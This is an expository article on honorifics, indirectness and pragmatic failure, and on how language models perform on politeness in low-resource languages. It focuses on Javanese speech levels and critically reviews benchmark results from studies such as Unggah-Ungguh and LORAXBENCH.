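# Politeness and pragmatic failure of language models in low-resource languages

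## Honorifics, indirectness and pragmatic failure

Many languages require speakers to show their relationship to the listener through their choice of words. Suppose a man of thirty in Germany asks a bank clerk, a woman of sixty whom he has never met, "Kannst du mir helfen?" ("Can you help me?"). She answers, "Kennen wir uns?" ("Do we know each other?"). His sentence is grammatical, but *du* is the "you" for friends, relatives and children, and adults who are not close normally expect *Sie*.

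Linguists call this a pragmatic failure, which means that someone produces or understands an utterance in a way that is wrong for the social situation, even if the grammar is right. The clerk heard under-politeness, a form less respectful than native speakers accept in that situation. Over-politeness is the opposite error. For example, a man who suddenly calls his wife *Sie* sounds cold or mocking.

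Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write in many languages with more elaborate politeness rules than German, and they learn most of those languages from far less text. A good score on grammar or general knowledge does not show whether a model's language is socially appropriate.

### How languages mark respect

An honorific is a word form that marks respect for the listener or for a person under discussion. Linguists have studied pronouns most closely. In *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, Helmbrecht compared the words for "you" in 207 languages. He found no polite form in 136, a distinction between familiar and polite forms in 49, including German, and more than two levels of politeness in 15. In the remaining seven, polite speakers mostly avoid pronouns and use titles or kinship terms instead. Marathi, spoken in western India, has several levels, with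 one form for family and intimates, others for people of higher status, and *āpaṇ* for priests, teachers and very formal occasions. Bangla has three words for "you".

Most of Africa falls in the area where Helmbrecht found no polite pronouns. However, Helmbrecht counted only second-person pronouns, and languages without polite forms of these can show respect in many other ways.

| Where the respect sits | Example | Word for word | Meaning and use |
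|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | German *Können Sie mir helfen?* | can / you (polite) / me / help | "Can you help me?", to an adult stranger |
| Verb form | Japanese *watashi ga ikimasu* | I / (subject) / go (polite ending) | "I'll go", to someone who is not a close friend |
| Separate vocabulary | Japanese *watashi ga mairimasu* | I / (subject) / go (humble verb, polite ending) | "I'll go", with the speaker placed lower |
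| Kinship term | Vietnamese *Ông có khỏe không?* | grandfather / have / well / not | "Are you well?", to an old man |
| Greeting | Japanese *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu* | please / favourably / request / do | "Nice to meet you"; literally, "Please treat me favourably" |
| Indirectness | German *Es zieht* | it / pulls | "There's a draught", as a hint to shut the window |

In the two Japanese sentences with "go", the ending *-masu* is polite to the listener, whatever the sentence is about. Replacing the ordinary verb *iku* with *mairu* lowers the person who goes, here the speaker. Javanese uses this kind of word substitution much more extensively, with graded sets of everyday words. Titles such as "Professor" serve the same function as the Vietnamese kinship term when a speaker uses them in place of "you".

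Indirectness, which is distinct from the use of honorifics, means conveying a request, refusal or offer without literally stating it. The German hint *Es zieht* ("There's a draft") contains no honorific, while "Schließen Sie das Fenster!" ("Shut the window!") uses the polite pronoun *Sie* but is still an order. A model could therefore use pronouns correctly and still miss every hint, or the reverse. Taking an offer literally is especially risky in Persian because of *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals.

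A model can also know the forms of address without knowing when to use them. German, French and Russian all have a familiar and a polite "you", but Helmbrecht points out that a French son-in-law says *vous* to his wife's mother, while a German one says *du*. Russians can switch to the familiar form and back for effect, but two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*. Cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies behaviour learned in one language to another, can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

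### Power, face and obligation

*The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (Brown and Gilman, 1960) gives the standard account of how speakers choose between such pronouns. It uses T for any familiar pronoun and V for any polite one, after Latin *tu* and *vos*, and explains the choice by two dimensions, power and solidarity. Under the power rule, the superior says T and receives V, as medieval masters did with their servants and parents with their children. Under the solidarity rule, both speakers use the same pronoun, which is T if they share something such as a family or profession and V if they have little in common. The rules conflict when a customer speaks to a waiter, because the customer's higher rank favours T and the distance between them favours V. They also conflict when a son speaks to his father, because the father's rank favours V and the family tie favours T.

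Brown and Gilman argued that, over the previous century, speakers had largely come to resolve such conflicts in favour of solidarity. They asked foreign students about six relationships of this sort, and one-sided usage made up only 11 per cent of the French answers, 12 per cent of the German and 27 per cent of the Italian. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since the respondents were 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all from upper-middle-class families and living in the United States. The change itself matters more here, because a novel from 1850 and a forum post from last year may follow different rules for the same pronoun, and a language model's training data may well include both.

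Power still plays a small part in the newer system, because the older or more senior person has the better right to propose the mutual T. It is not obvious how this applies to a chatbot, which has no age or rank. A tester can avoid this problem by asking the model to write for human characters whose relationship the prompt describes.

In 1987 Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published a much wider theory of politeness that took in both dimensions. Its central term is face, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, summarises its two sides: negative face is the want of freedom from imposition, and positive face is the want of approval. Asking, ordering, offering or even just addressing someone impinges on face to some degree, and Brown and Levinson call this a face-threatening act. A speaker can do the act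 baldly, soften it, hint at it or leave it undone. The weight of the act determines how much softening it needs, and they write that weight as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in that culture. Borrowing a pen from a sister scores low on all three, while asking a new employer for a month's leave scores high. The theory also covers honorifics. In Helmbrecht's account, a plural pronoun such as French *vous* probably became polite because it referred to one person less directly.

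Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, objected that this account does not fit Japanese. Matsumoto gave the example of "Today is Saturday", which can be *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* or *kyoo wa doyoobi de gozaimasu*. The speaker has to choose a form according to who is listening, even though there is no imposition to soften. If every honorific repaired a threat to face, every Japanese sentence would have to contain a threat. Matsumoto concluded that the forms acknowledge a relationship.

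Ide distinguished discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), in which a speaker follows what the situation requires, from volition, in which a speaker chooses a strategy such as joking or seeking agreement. Honorifics fall under discernment, and neglecting them gives offence, whereas the strategies of volition are optional. Ide and her colleagues thought discernment was more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English.

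Pizziconi accepts that honorifics appear even where nothing threatens face, but rejects much of what Matsumoto and Ide concluded from this. She disputes Matsumoto's claim that the wish to preserve one's own territory is alien to Japanese people, citing evidence that Japanese speakers, like English ones, soften statements that intrude on someone else's territory, for instance by saying "aren't you a bit overexcited?" instead of "you're overexcited". She also notes that Ide's earlier work described speakers using or dropping honorifics to create distance or intimacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they passively obey a rule. In her view, concern for face is common across cultures, but cultures differ in what counts as a loss of face and in how openly speakers must attend to it.

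This seems the more defensible position. The Saturday sentence proves that a speaker must choose some form, but not that only one form is acceptable in every situation. A fair test of a model has to allow several answers where native speakers would accept them.

Even so, a model writing Japanese has to choose a level of politeness just to say that today is Saturday, because no form is neutral. English is full of volitional politeness (thanks, apologies, requests in the form of questions), so training in English could plausibly teach a model habits that carry over to other languages. But no English sentence shows which of the three Japanese endings to use. On theory alone, softening should transfer from English more readily than honorifics do, though softening that suits an American may well seem evasive to someone else.

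### Wrong form or wrong relationship

The main distinction in the study of these errors comes from the linguist Jenny Thomas, who divided pragmatic failure into two types in 1983. She defined pragmatic failure as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021). The first type, pragmalinguistic failure, is a problem of language in which speakers use the wrong form for what they intend to convey. For example, Russians often use *konechno* ("of course") as a friendly yes. A speaker who does the same in English, answering "Is it a good restaurant?" with "Of course", seems to be calling the question stupid.

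Sociopragmatic failure occurs when people misread their relationship or what it permits. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited*, a study of Brazilians and Americans, describes a real message that bluntly asked, "Will she allow me to take sociolinguistics?" The English is correct, but the receiver found the question discourteous because it ignored the unequal power between the writer and the receiver.

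A model's output can show both types of failure. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a German letter requesting a heating repair from a landlord the user barely knows. If the letter uses *du*, the fault is probably sociopragmatic, because *du* addresses the landlord as a friend. If it uses "Sie sollen die Heizung reparieren", the pronoun is right and the fault is pragmalinguistic. *Sollen* looks like the English "should", but the sentence means roughly "you are to repair the heating", which is an order rather than a polite request.

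Thomas acknowledged that the types can be hard to tell apart, and this is harder still with models, because the letter alone does not show how the error arose. The model might use *du* because it misclassifies landlords as people to address informally, or because it uses *du* with everybody. A tester can ask the model separately which form a tenant should use. A correct answer alongside a wrong letter would suggest that the error arises when the model produces the text, although its answer about etiquette may not reflect what shaped the letter. The fix depends on the type of error, since more examples of polite requests would help with *sollen* but would do little for a model that misidentifies who should receive them.

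### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or annotated data for training and testing, regardless of how many people speak it. Researchers do not use the term consistently. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found definitions based on politics and money, the availability of speakers and experts, data and software, and how much say a community has in what gets built. The most common criterion was a shortage of data, usually labelled data. By one estimate, in *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, over 90 per cent of the world's 7,170 languages are low-resource. The category therefore includes languages with very little in common.

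The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Somali has about 25 million first-language speakers and Dutch about 24 million, yet *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that Dutch has many dedicated text collections, far larger than any available for Somali or neighbouring languages in the Horn of Africa. Quechua has millions of speakers but lacks the resources for good language software. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) cites Finnish as a language whose smaller number of speakers does not make it low-resource.

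The amount of research on a language does not closely follow its number of speakers. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counted 204 papers on Amharic, which has 57 million speakers, and 73 on Hausa, which has 77 million. The paper attributes the difference to institutions, available data and language policy.

Models can also do well in languages with little text. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on factual questions in English and four Nigerian languages. Average accuracy was highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Pidgin had the smallest drop from English, even though it had the fewest Wikipedia articles of the four, about 1,600, because a model can understand much of it from English. Models differed widely. On questions about Britain and the United States, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all the knowledge they showed in English when asked in a Nigerian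 language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

These results concern factual knowledge, and a model that can name a capital city in Yoruba may still greet an elder badly. But they are a reason to be cautious about the published tests of politeness, because most used models from 2024 and 2025, and those models' failures may not persist in their successors.

### Where a model could learn register, or lose it

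A register is a variety of a language suited to a kind of situation or relationship, such as formal or casual speech. A language model first learns registers in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing, so the kind of writing matters as well as the amount. An encyclopaedia article about a river does not address anyone, so a model could learn to write fluent prose from many such articles and still see hardly any examples of a respectful "you". Dialogue in novels and subtitles would help more, but the way people speak to their grandmothers may barely appear in writing at all.

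Instruction tuning comes next. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case requests paired with good responses. For a small language, the cheap way to get these examples is to translate English ones. English "you" doesn't indicate respect, so the translator, whether human or machine, has to choose a form that does. If the translator always chooses the same form, the examples train the model to use it for everyone.

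Preference tuning then trains the model towards responses that people or other models rated as better. Native speakers can mark down a rude pronoun, but this stage does little to correct the error if raters don't notice it or if nearly all the ratings concern English. The model could even lose variety it learned in pretraining, because raters approve of one mild, helpful tone in most English conversations. These mechanisms are plausible but not established. To show that one of them caused a particular failure, a researcher would need to compare the same model before and after the relevant training stage.

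### Four abilities that tests measure

A claim that a model "handles honorifics" can mean several things. The least demanding is that the model recognises a form, for example by labelling the Japanese verb *ikimasu* as polite. The ending *-masu* is enough to identify it, so a model can score highly without understanding anything about the people involved.

Readers often need context to understand honorifics. Vietnamese *ông* ("grandfather") can refer to the speaker, the listener or someone else, and a reader has to work out which from the conversation. Readers make the same kind of inference to recognise that a remark about a draught may be a request to close a window.

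Choosing a form from context is even harder. For example, the model reads that a pupil is writing to a headteacher and must select the right "you". Scores depend heavily on how the test is designed. With two options, guessing gets half the answers right, and a model that always picks the polite form will score highly if most of the situations are formal. A good test therefore includes situations where the polite form is wrong.

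The last ability is keeping to the chosen form throughout generated text. A German letter that opens with *Sie* must use it in every pronoun and verb, and a single *dein* ("your", familiar) in the third paragraph makes the letter inconsistent. Dialogue is harder because the model must track the forms each pair of characters uses. These may differ within a pair, as when a German adult says *du* to a child and receives *Sie*. Multiple-choice questions do not expose lapses of this kind. Models also do not always master the easier tasks first. A model may write an acceptable greeting and then fail a quiz about it, just as many people speak their own language tactfully but could not label its verb forms.

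## Javanese speech levels

Javanese has speech levels, which are registers that differ mainly in vocabulary. Speakers form them by combining graded sets of everyday words. Modern descriptions usually list four levels: ngoko, ngoko alus, krama and krama alus.

Javanese has an estimated 84 to 98 million speakers, but a model has little written Javanese to learn from. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Javanese Wikipedia held less than 50 megabytes of articles and the Italian one more than 3 gigabytes, although the two languages have similar numbers of speakers.

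### One sentence at four levels

*Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of models on these levels. Its corpus, Unggah-Ungguh, is named after the Javanese term for speech etiquette and includes many sentences written at all four levels.

| Level | Sentence | Polite to the listener | Honours Srini |
|---|---|---|---|
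| Ngoko | Mbak Srini *mangan* pecel *ajange* pincuk | no | no |
| Ngoko alus | Mbak Srini *dhahar* pecel *ambenge* pincuk | no | yes |
| Krama | Mbak Srini *nedha* pecel *ajangipun* pincuk | yes | no |
| Krama alus | Mbak Srini *dhahar* pecel *ambengipun* pincuk | yes | yes |

Four of the six words never change: *Mbak* (a title for a young woman, literally "older sister"), *Srini*, *pecel* and *pincuk* (the banana leaf). *Mangan*, *nedha* and *dhahar* all mean "eat". Speakers use *nedha*, the krama word, to be polite to the listener. They use *dhahar*, which belongs to a further honorific vocabulary called krama inggil, to honour the person who eats, whoever is listening. The word for the plate can show both kinds of respect. Speakers change *ajang* to *ambeng* to honour Srini, because the plate is hers, and change the ending *-e* to *-ipun* to be polite to the listener.

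A speaker therefore has to decide how much respect to show the listener and how much to show the person under discussion. Ngoko alus suits telling a close friend about Srini when both look up to Srini, and krama suits telling a stranger about Srini when Srini needs no special honour. Farhansyah and colleagues mostly describe the levels as a scale from informal to refined, which hides that ngoko alus shows respect for the person discussed while krama shows it for the listener.

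The two decisions merge when the listener is also the subject. "Bring that orange!" is *Nggawaa jeruk kuwi!* in ngoko and *Panjenengan ngampil jeram menika!* in krama alus, which share no words. However, speakers do not honour themselves. A student telling a teacher what he ate should be polite to the teacher but should not use the honorific *dhahar* for his own eating. A model that always picked the most honorific words would wrongly use *dhahar* here.

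### Recognising a level

The corpus contains 4,024 sentences: 1,419 in ngoko, 590 in ngoko alus, 1,414 in krama and 601 in krama alus. Most come from a dictionary of speech etiquette and the rest from handbooks. One native speaker corrected the scanned text, and a second checked every sentence and fixed 58 remaining errors. The corpus thus records what reference books recommend, which may differ from what people say at home.

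Farhansyah and colleagues used it to test models on four tasks: labeling a sentence's level, rewriting it at another level, translating it to and from Indonesian (which has no comparable levels), and writing short conversations for 160 scenarios. They ran each task once on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and on five open models with eight or nine billion parameters. Three of the open models were regional: Sailor2 for Southeast Asia and two versions of SahabatAI for Indonesia.

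The labelling task was zero-shot, so the prompt contained no worked examples. It named the four levels without defining them. GPT-4o had the best result of the seven models, labelling 53.5 per cent of the sentences correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro managed 50.7 per cent. Two of the open models, Sailor2 and Gemma 2, scored below the 35.3 per cent that answering "ngoko" every time would achieve.

A method that uses no language model did far better, and was right 88.4 per cent of the time. It looks up each word in a Javanese dictionary, picks the speech level that most of the words belong to, and adjusts the result if the sentence contains honorific or casual vocabulary. Javanese DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on four-fifths of the corpus, reached 95.7 per cent on the remaining fifth.

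The fine-tuned model had the advantage of having learned the reference books' own labelling, and it may also have seen a test sentence's meaning at another level during training. To check this, the researchers kept all versions of a sentence on the same side of the train-test split, and accuracy was still 93.1 per cent. The dictionary method is the more informative comparison because it involved no training on the corpus. Its score means that a word list and a few rules are enough for most sentences, so GPT-4o either did not know which words belonged to which level or did not apply what it knew.

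GPT-4o's results for each level show where it went wrong. Recall is the share of a level's sentences that the model labelled correctly, and precision is how often it was right when it used that label. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

| Level | Share of corpus | Recall | Precision | Share of GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 35% | 91.1% | 78.0% | about 41% |
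| Ngoko alus | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Krama | 35% | 26.0% | 53.5% | about 17% |
| Krama alus | 15% | 82.4% | 29.9% | about 41% |

GPT-4o never answered "ngoko alus". It labelled 44 per cent of the ngoko alus sentences as krama alus, 31 per cent as ngoko and 24 per cent as krama. The figures also imply that it labelled more than half of the plain krama sentences as krama alus. In effect, it sorted Javanese into casual and very polite, and mostly missed the distinction between respect for the listener and respect for the person being discussed. Defining the levels in the prompt might have helped, since "krama alus" means "refined krama" and a model could easily take it as a name for polite Javanese in general.

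These numbers do not fit the paper's summary very well, which reports a strong tendency to label text as ngoko. Some of the small models did have this tendency. By the same calculation, Sailor2 labelled about 88 per cent of all sentences as ngoko. But GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro overused krama alus much more than ngoko, and Gemma 2 labelled about 69 per cent of the sentences as krama. The evidence for a general bias towards ngoko is stronger in the tasks where models had to write.

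### Rewriting, and the copy baseline

For rewriting and translation, Farhansyah and colleagues scored the output with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a text matches a reference translation. It counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers pool the counts over all sentences and usually multiply the result by 100.

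BLEU is a weak measure for this task because it gives credit for words that don't need to change. If a model is asked to turn the ngoko sentence about Srini into ngoko alus and simply repeats it, four of the six words still match the reference, even though the model has changed neither of the two words it needed to. Farhansyah and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores with a copy baseline, which is the score for returning the input unchanged.

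The table gives GPT-4o's score for each direction, followed by the copy baseline.

| From | To ngoko | To ngoko alus | To krama | To krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | – | 23.7 / 30.3 | 22.9 / 10.1 | 19.7 / 8.2 |
| Ngoko alus | 38.8 / 30.0 | – | 16.8 / 8.7 | 35.0 / 28.1 |
| Krama | 36.8 / 10.0 | 17.7 / 8.7 | – | 32.6 / 31.5 |
| Krama alus | 29.9 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 28.1 | 25.6 / 31.4 | – |

GPT-4o beat copying in nine of the twelve directions. The exceptions were ngoko to ngoko alus, krama alus to ngoko alus, and krama alus to krama. Its success from krama to krama alus should not count for much, because the margin was about one point in a single run. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat copying in four directions. The open models never did and rarely scored above 1, partly because several tended to answer in Indonesian or invent new content.

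The paper also reports chrF++ scores, which compare sequences of characters as well as words and so give credit for a partly correct word. It states that GPT-4o beat the baseline in every direction on this measure, but its own figures show GPT-4o losing in the same three directions.

They conclude that models have trouble with neighbouring levels, but the three failures suggest a narrower problem with ngoko alus and krama, the levels at which a speaker honours one person without honouring the other. All three were attempts to write one of these two levels. GPT-4o beat copying in every direction that led to plain ngoko or krama alus, where respect is either absent or general, which is consistent with its labelling errors.

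GPT-4o only partly succeeded in converting the ngoko question *Rambutmu ambune kok wangi, nganggo sampo apa?* ("Your hair smells nice, what shampoo do you use?") into krama alus. It changed "your" to the respectful *panjenengan* and "what" to *punapa*, but it kept the ngoko words for the smell and for "use", and it kept *rambut* for "hair" where the reference has the honorific *rikma*. The result is a mostly casual sentence with a polite pronoun. BLEU also counts *punapa* as an error because the reference has *menapa*, an accepted variant of the same word. Low scores therefore overstate the number of real mistakes, though it is hard to say by how much without a native speaker's ratings.

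The lean towards ngoko is clearest in translation from Indonesian. GPT-4o scored 27.8 into ngoko, 14.5 into ngoko alus, 14.3 into krama and 15.6 into krama alus. Its scores from Javanese into Indonesian varied less, from 38.3 for ngoko to 27.5 for krama alus. Scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that GPT-4o could interpret respectful Javanese much better than it could write it. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a less regular pattern, scoring 16.8 into ngoko, 14.9 into krama and about 7 into each of the alus levels.

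### Conversations, and what always choosing ngoko would score

*BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a later test of social language in Bangla, describes Unggah-Ungguh as mainly a test of sentence-level transformations. That is fair for the first three tasks, in which the model is either given the name of the level or has to supply it, but not for the conversation task, in which it has to work out the level from the speakers' relationship.

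Each scenario gives two roles and a context in English, and the model writes one line for each speaker in turn. In one scenario, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses, and the context states that the grandchild has the lower status. The expected levels are krama alus for the grandchild and ngoko for the grandmother. Javanese DistilBERT, the fine-tuned classifier from the labelling task, then assigns a level to each line, and the line counts as correct if that level matches the expected one.

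Every model scored higher for speaker B than for speaker A. GPT-4o scored 43.1 per cent for A and 60.0 per cent for B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46.3 and 60.0 per cent. Yet Farhansyah and colleagues write that models consistently did better for speaker A, and infer from this that models are better at opening a conversation than at replying.

The mix of levels explains the apparent contradiction. Of speaker A's 160 lines, 69 should be in ngoko and 74 in krama alus. Of speaker B's, 97 should be in ngoko and 37 in krama alus. Overall accuracy weights each level by how common it is, so a model that is good at ngoko and poor at everything else will do better on B's lines. Suppose it gets 90 per cent of ngoko lines right for both speakers, but 10 per cent of the other lines right for A and 5 per cent for B. Its total is then about 45 per cent for A and 57 per cent for B, even though it did equally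 well on both speakers' ngoko lines and better on A's other lines.

The claim about opening and replying rests on the level-by-level results, in which speaker B scored higher than speaker A only for ngoko, but it doesn't follow from them. Speaker A is much more often the person who owes respect, so the comparison mixes up who speaks first with who ranks lower. Precision, one of the study's measures, also tends to rise when a level is more common, and krama alus is twice as common in A's lines as in B's. Running each scenario again with the roles reversed would separate these effects.

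A program that answered everything in ngoko would score 43.1 per cent for A and 60.6 per cent for B. GPT-4o also scored 43.1 per cent for A, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sailor2, with 48.8 per cent, did better. No model beat 60.6 per cent for B. The scores therefore provide almost no evidence that the models adjusted their speech to the relationship, and the authors report that the conversations were mostly in ngoko. The models could still have written some krama, because a few correct krama lines could offset a few wrong ones.

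The errors are also socially damaging. A grandchild speaking ngoko to a grandmother who expects krama alus is an obvious case of under-politeness.

In a second round, the researchers added a short guide to the prompt on when to use each level. This made little difference. GPT-4o went from 43.1 to 42.5 per cent for A and stayed at 60.0 for B. Because the prompt now stated both the relationship and the relevant rule, difficulty in producing the forms is a more likely explanation than ignorance of etiquette. In Thomas's terms, the failure looks more pragmalinguistic than sociopragmatic. The test can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't ask the models to name their target level.

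The models could sometimes match the speech level to the speaker. For a scene in which a grandfather gives his grandchild pocket money, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a casual line for the grandfather and a reply in polite krama for the grandchild, *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandfather. I will study hard"). Other output was barely Javanese. Gemma 2 answered a request for directions in colloquial Indonesian, with *Maaf Pak, aku kurang tau kok. Aku baru di sini*.

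That last line also shows the limits of grading by classifier. DistilBERT was trained on clean reference-book sentences and assigns one of four Javanese levels to any input, even Indonesian. Its 95.7 per cent accuracy on book sentences is weak evidence of its accuracy on muddled ones. It also classifies each line separately, so it can confirm that a line contains honorific words but not that they honour the right person. A student who used *dhahar* of himself could pass. Each line also has only one correct level, although native speakers might well accept two. For instance, one scenario expects krama from a student answering a teacher, but the paper's description of the task gives krama alus for a student addressing a teacher.

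### Reading the formal register

Later in 2025, Aji and Cohn's *LORAXBENCH* tested whether models understand formal text, without asking them to write any. The benchmark covers Indonesian and 19 other languages of Indonesia. For three of the languages, native-speaking translators wrote the same material in both casual and formal registers.

The benchmark has six tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering the same questions without the passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, picking the more likely cause or effect, answering questions about Indonesian culture, and translating into Indonesian. A model can get full marks without choosing a speech level or using any respectful words.

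The registers differ a great deal, as the authors' counts of distinct words show.

| | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual / formal register | ngoko / krama | loma / lemes | enja'iya / engghi ethen |
| Distinct words in the formal text | 3,621 | 3,559 | 4,273 |
| Of these, also in the casual text | 2,130 (59%) | 2,540 (71%) | 2,142 (50%) |
| BLEU between the two versions | 8.0 | 13.0 | 7.3 |

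The Javanese BLEU of 8.0 is close to the copy baseline in Unggah-Ungguh, where leaving a sentence unchanged between ngoko and krama scores about 10. The distance between the two levels is therefore similar in two corpora from different sources.

Models did better on ngoko than on krama. Aji and Cohn call this consistent across all models and tasks, which is slightly too strong. In their full results, ngoko was ahead in 100 of 124 combinations of model and task, krama was ahead in 21, and three were ties. Some of the exceptions come from very small models that were close to guessing. The size of the gap varied widely. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 64.7 per cent on ngoko to 54.2 on krama when judging whether one statement followed from another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest commercial model in the test, lost less than two points in three tasks and did marginally better on krama in the other three. Reading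 krama was therefore no longer much of a problem for the stronger models of mid-2025. Unggah-Ungguh had already suggested that reading was easier for models than writing.

The other two languages have no such pattern. In Sundanese, 17 of 21 models did better in the formal register when judging whether one statement follows from another, but 14 of 20 did better in the casual register on questions about culture. In both Sundanese and Madurese, 18 of 20 models translated into Indonesian better from the formal register, sometimes by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 88.2 on formal Sundanese and 78.6 on casual. The Madurese result is especially odd because the translation task reuses sentences from the task of judging statements, where most models did better on the casual version.

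### Does the available text explain the bias?

Aji and Cohn argue that ngoko is easier to find in writing because it is the everyday variety, whereas people write krama less often and only in particular situations. They say that Sundanese and Madurese speakers use their formal registers more, including on the internet, which would explain why those registers are not at a disadvantage. Farhansyah and colleagues also blame the shortage of text in the higher levels.

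Farhansyah and colleagues measured the mix of speech levels in nine other Javanese datasets. Ngoko, the informal level, made up 89 per cent of Javanese Wikipedia and 75 per cent of the largest dataset, a speech-recognition training set with 185,000 entries. Only one small translation corpus was mostly krama, the polite level. Models trained on text like this will get far more examples of *mangan*, the ngoko word for "eat", than of its honorific equivalent, *dhahar*.

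Frequency doesn't predict every result, though. In the large speech collection, krama is about ten times as common as krama alus (19.5 per cent against 1.8), yet GPT-4o translated into krama alus slightly better than into krama. One possible reason is that the two levels share most of their vocabulary, so text in one helps with the other. If so, a count of sentences per level is too crude a measure of what a model could have learned.

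The comparison with Sundanese and Madurese is weaker still. Aji and Cohn did not measure how much formal text exists in either language. They note that Sundanese Wikipedia is written in the casual register, loma, which by their own argument should favour loma. The translators are another possible cause, since eight people translated the formal Madurese and 16 the casual. If the formal translators stayed closer to the Indonesian original, their text would be easier to translate back, regardless of the models' training data. One published Sundanese example fits this explanation, because the formal version keeps the "his" in "his soldiers" and the casual one drops it. A single sentence doesn't establish the point, but comparing each version's word order and length with the original would be an easy way to test it.

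Vocabulary alone can't be the explanation either. The two registers of Madurese differ more in vocabulary than those of Javanese, yet models don't consistently perform worse in the formal one.

The best way to test the explanation is to train a model on more krama and see whether it improves. *From Corpus to Benchmark* (2025) reports roughly such a test, which fine-tuned three translation models on just 1,000 pairs of Indonesian and krama sentences. The models' earlier Javanese training was mostly or entirely in ngoko. The paper concludes that a small, good corpus is enough for such models to translate krama well. This supports the view that krama is hard for models because they have seen little of it, not because of its grammar. However, the test covers only translation at a speech level fixed in advance, and a model that can write krama still has to learn when to use it.

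### A retest in 2026

Prayoga, Ermawan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels*, used the Unggah-Ungguh corpus and had Gemini translate 500 Indonesian sentences into each of three speech levels. They used Gemini's public chat interface and did not name the version, though their preliminary trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores below are BLEU scores.

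| Translation from Indonesian | Ngoko | Krama | Krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Farhansyah and colleagues) | 27.8 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Farhansyah and colleagues) | 16.8 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemini, version not named (Prayoga and colleagues) | 43.0 | 24.9 | 42.8 |

The newer Gemini did about as well in krama alus as in ngoko, so the lean towards ngoko had disappeared at the highest speech level. Some of the gain may come from the set-up. Only selected sentences were used, and the prompt, written in Indonesian, explained that krama alus is for a listener or subject who deserves great respect. The corpus had also been public for about a year, so some of the answers may have been in Gemini's training data. These factors seem unlikely to account for all of the rise from 7 to 43, but they make its real size uncertain.

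Krama was now the weak level, and scarcity is a poor explanation here because krama alus is rarer. Gemini may have added honorific words where the reference has none. That would be over-politeness, and the same confusion of krama with krama alus that GPT-4o showed in labelling. This is only a guess, because Prayoga and colleagues did not break down the errors or use human raters. They also left out ngoko alus, the level at which GPT-4o had done worst.

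The same paper reports that fine-tuning M2M100, an older translation model, raised its krama score from 2.4 to 40.9. That would be strong evidence for the data explanation, but unless one of the paper's numbers is wrong, the training set included the test set. The paper reports training on 3,434 sentences and holding out 1,500 for testing, but the corpus has only 3,434 sentences at these three levels.

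One of the published outputs also supports this. Asked for a krama sentence about red clothes, the fine-tuned M2M100 produced the corpus's ngoko version word for word. For another model, NLLB-200, the scores before and after fine-tuning are identical to six decimal places, which suggests that the authors tested the original model twice. None of this affects the Gemini result, since they did not train Gemini.

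The newer Gemini could write good krama alus on request. The most practical open question is whether it would choose krama alus for the grandchild with the glasses if the user just asked for a conversation in Javanese. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the conversation task on a 2026 model.

### Which Javanese should a model use?

All these tests use the reference books, or a professional translator's krama, as a standard that many Javanese speakers could not meet. Aji and colleagues note that not every speaker understands krama and that the number who can use it is falling. In a survey of teenagers, *Exploring Teenager's Language Attitudes towards Javanese Language*, 41.7 per cent of respondents were fluent in ngoko and only 4.7 per cent in krama. Younger people often speak Indonesian to their elders instead, which avoids the choice of level.

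A model that writes mostly ngoko seems to match how people write Javanese to friends, and answering a teenager's joke in krama alus would be an error. But speakers who lack krama do not generally think ngoko is fine for a grandmother. Many know they ought to use something else, and they switch to Indonesian to avoid using ngoko with her. Low fluency in krama is therefore not evidence that under-politeness has become acceptable.

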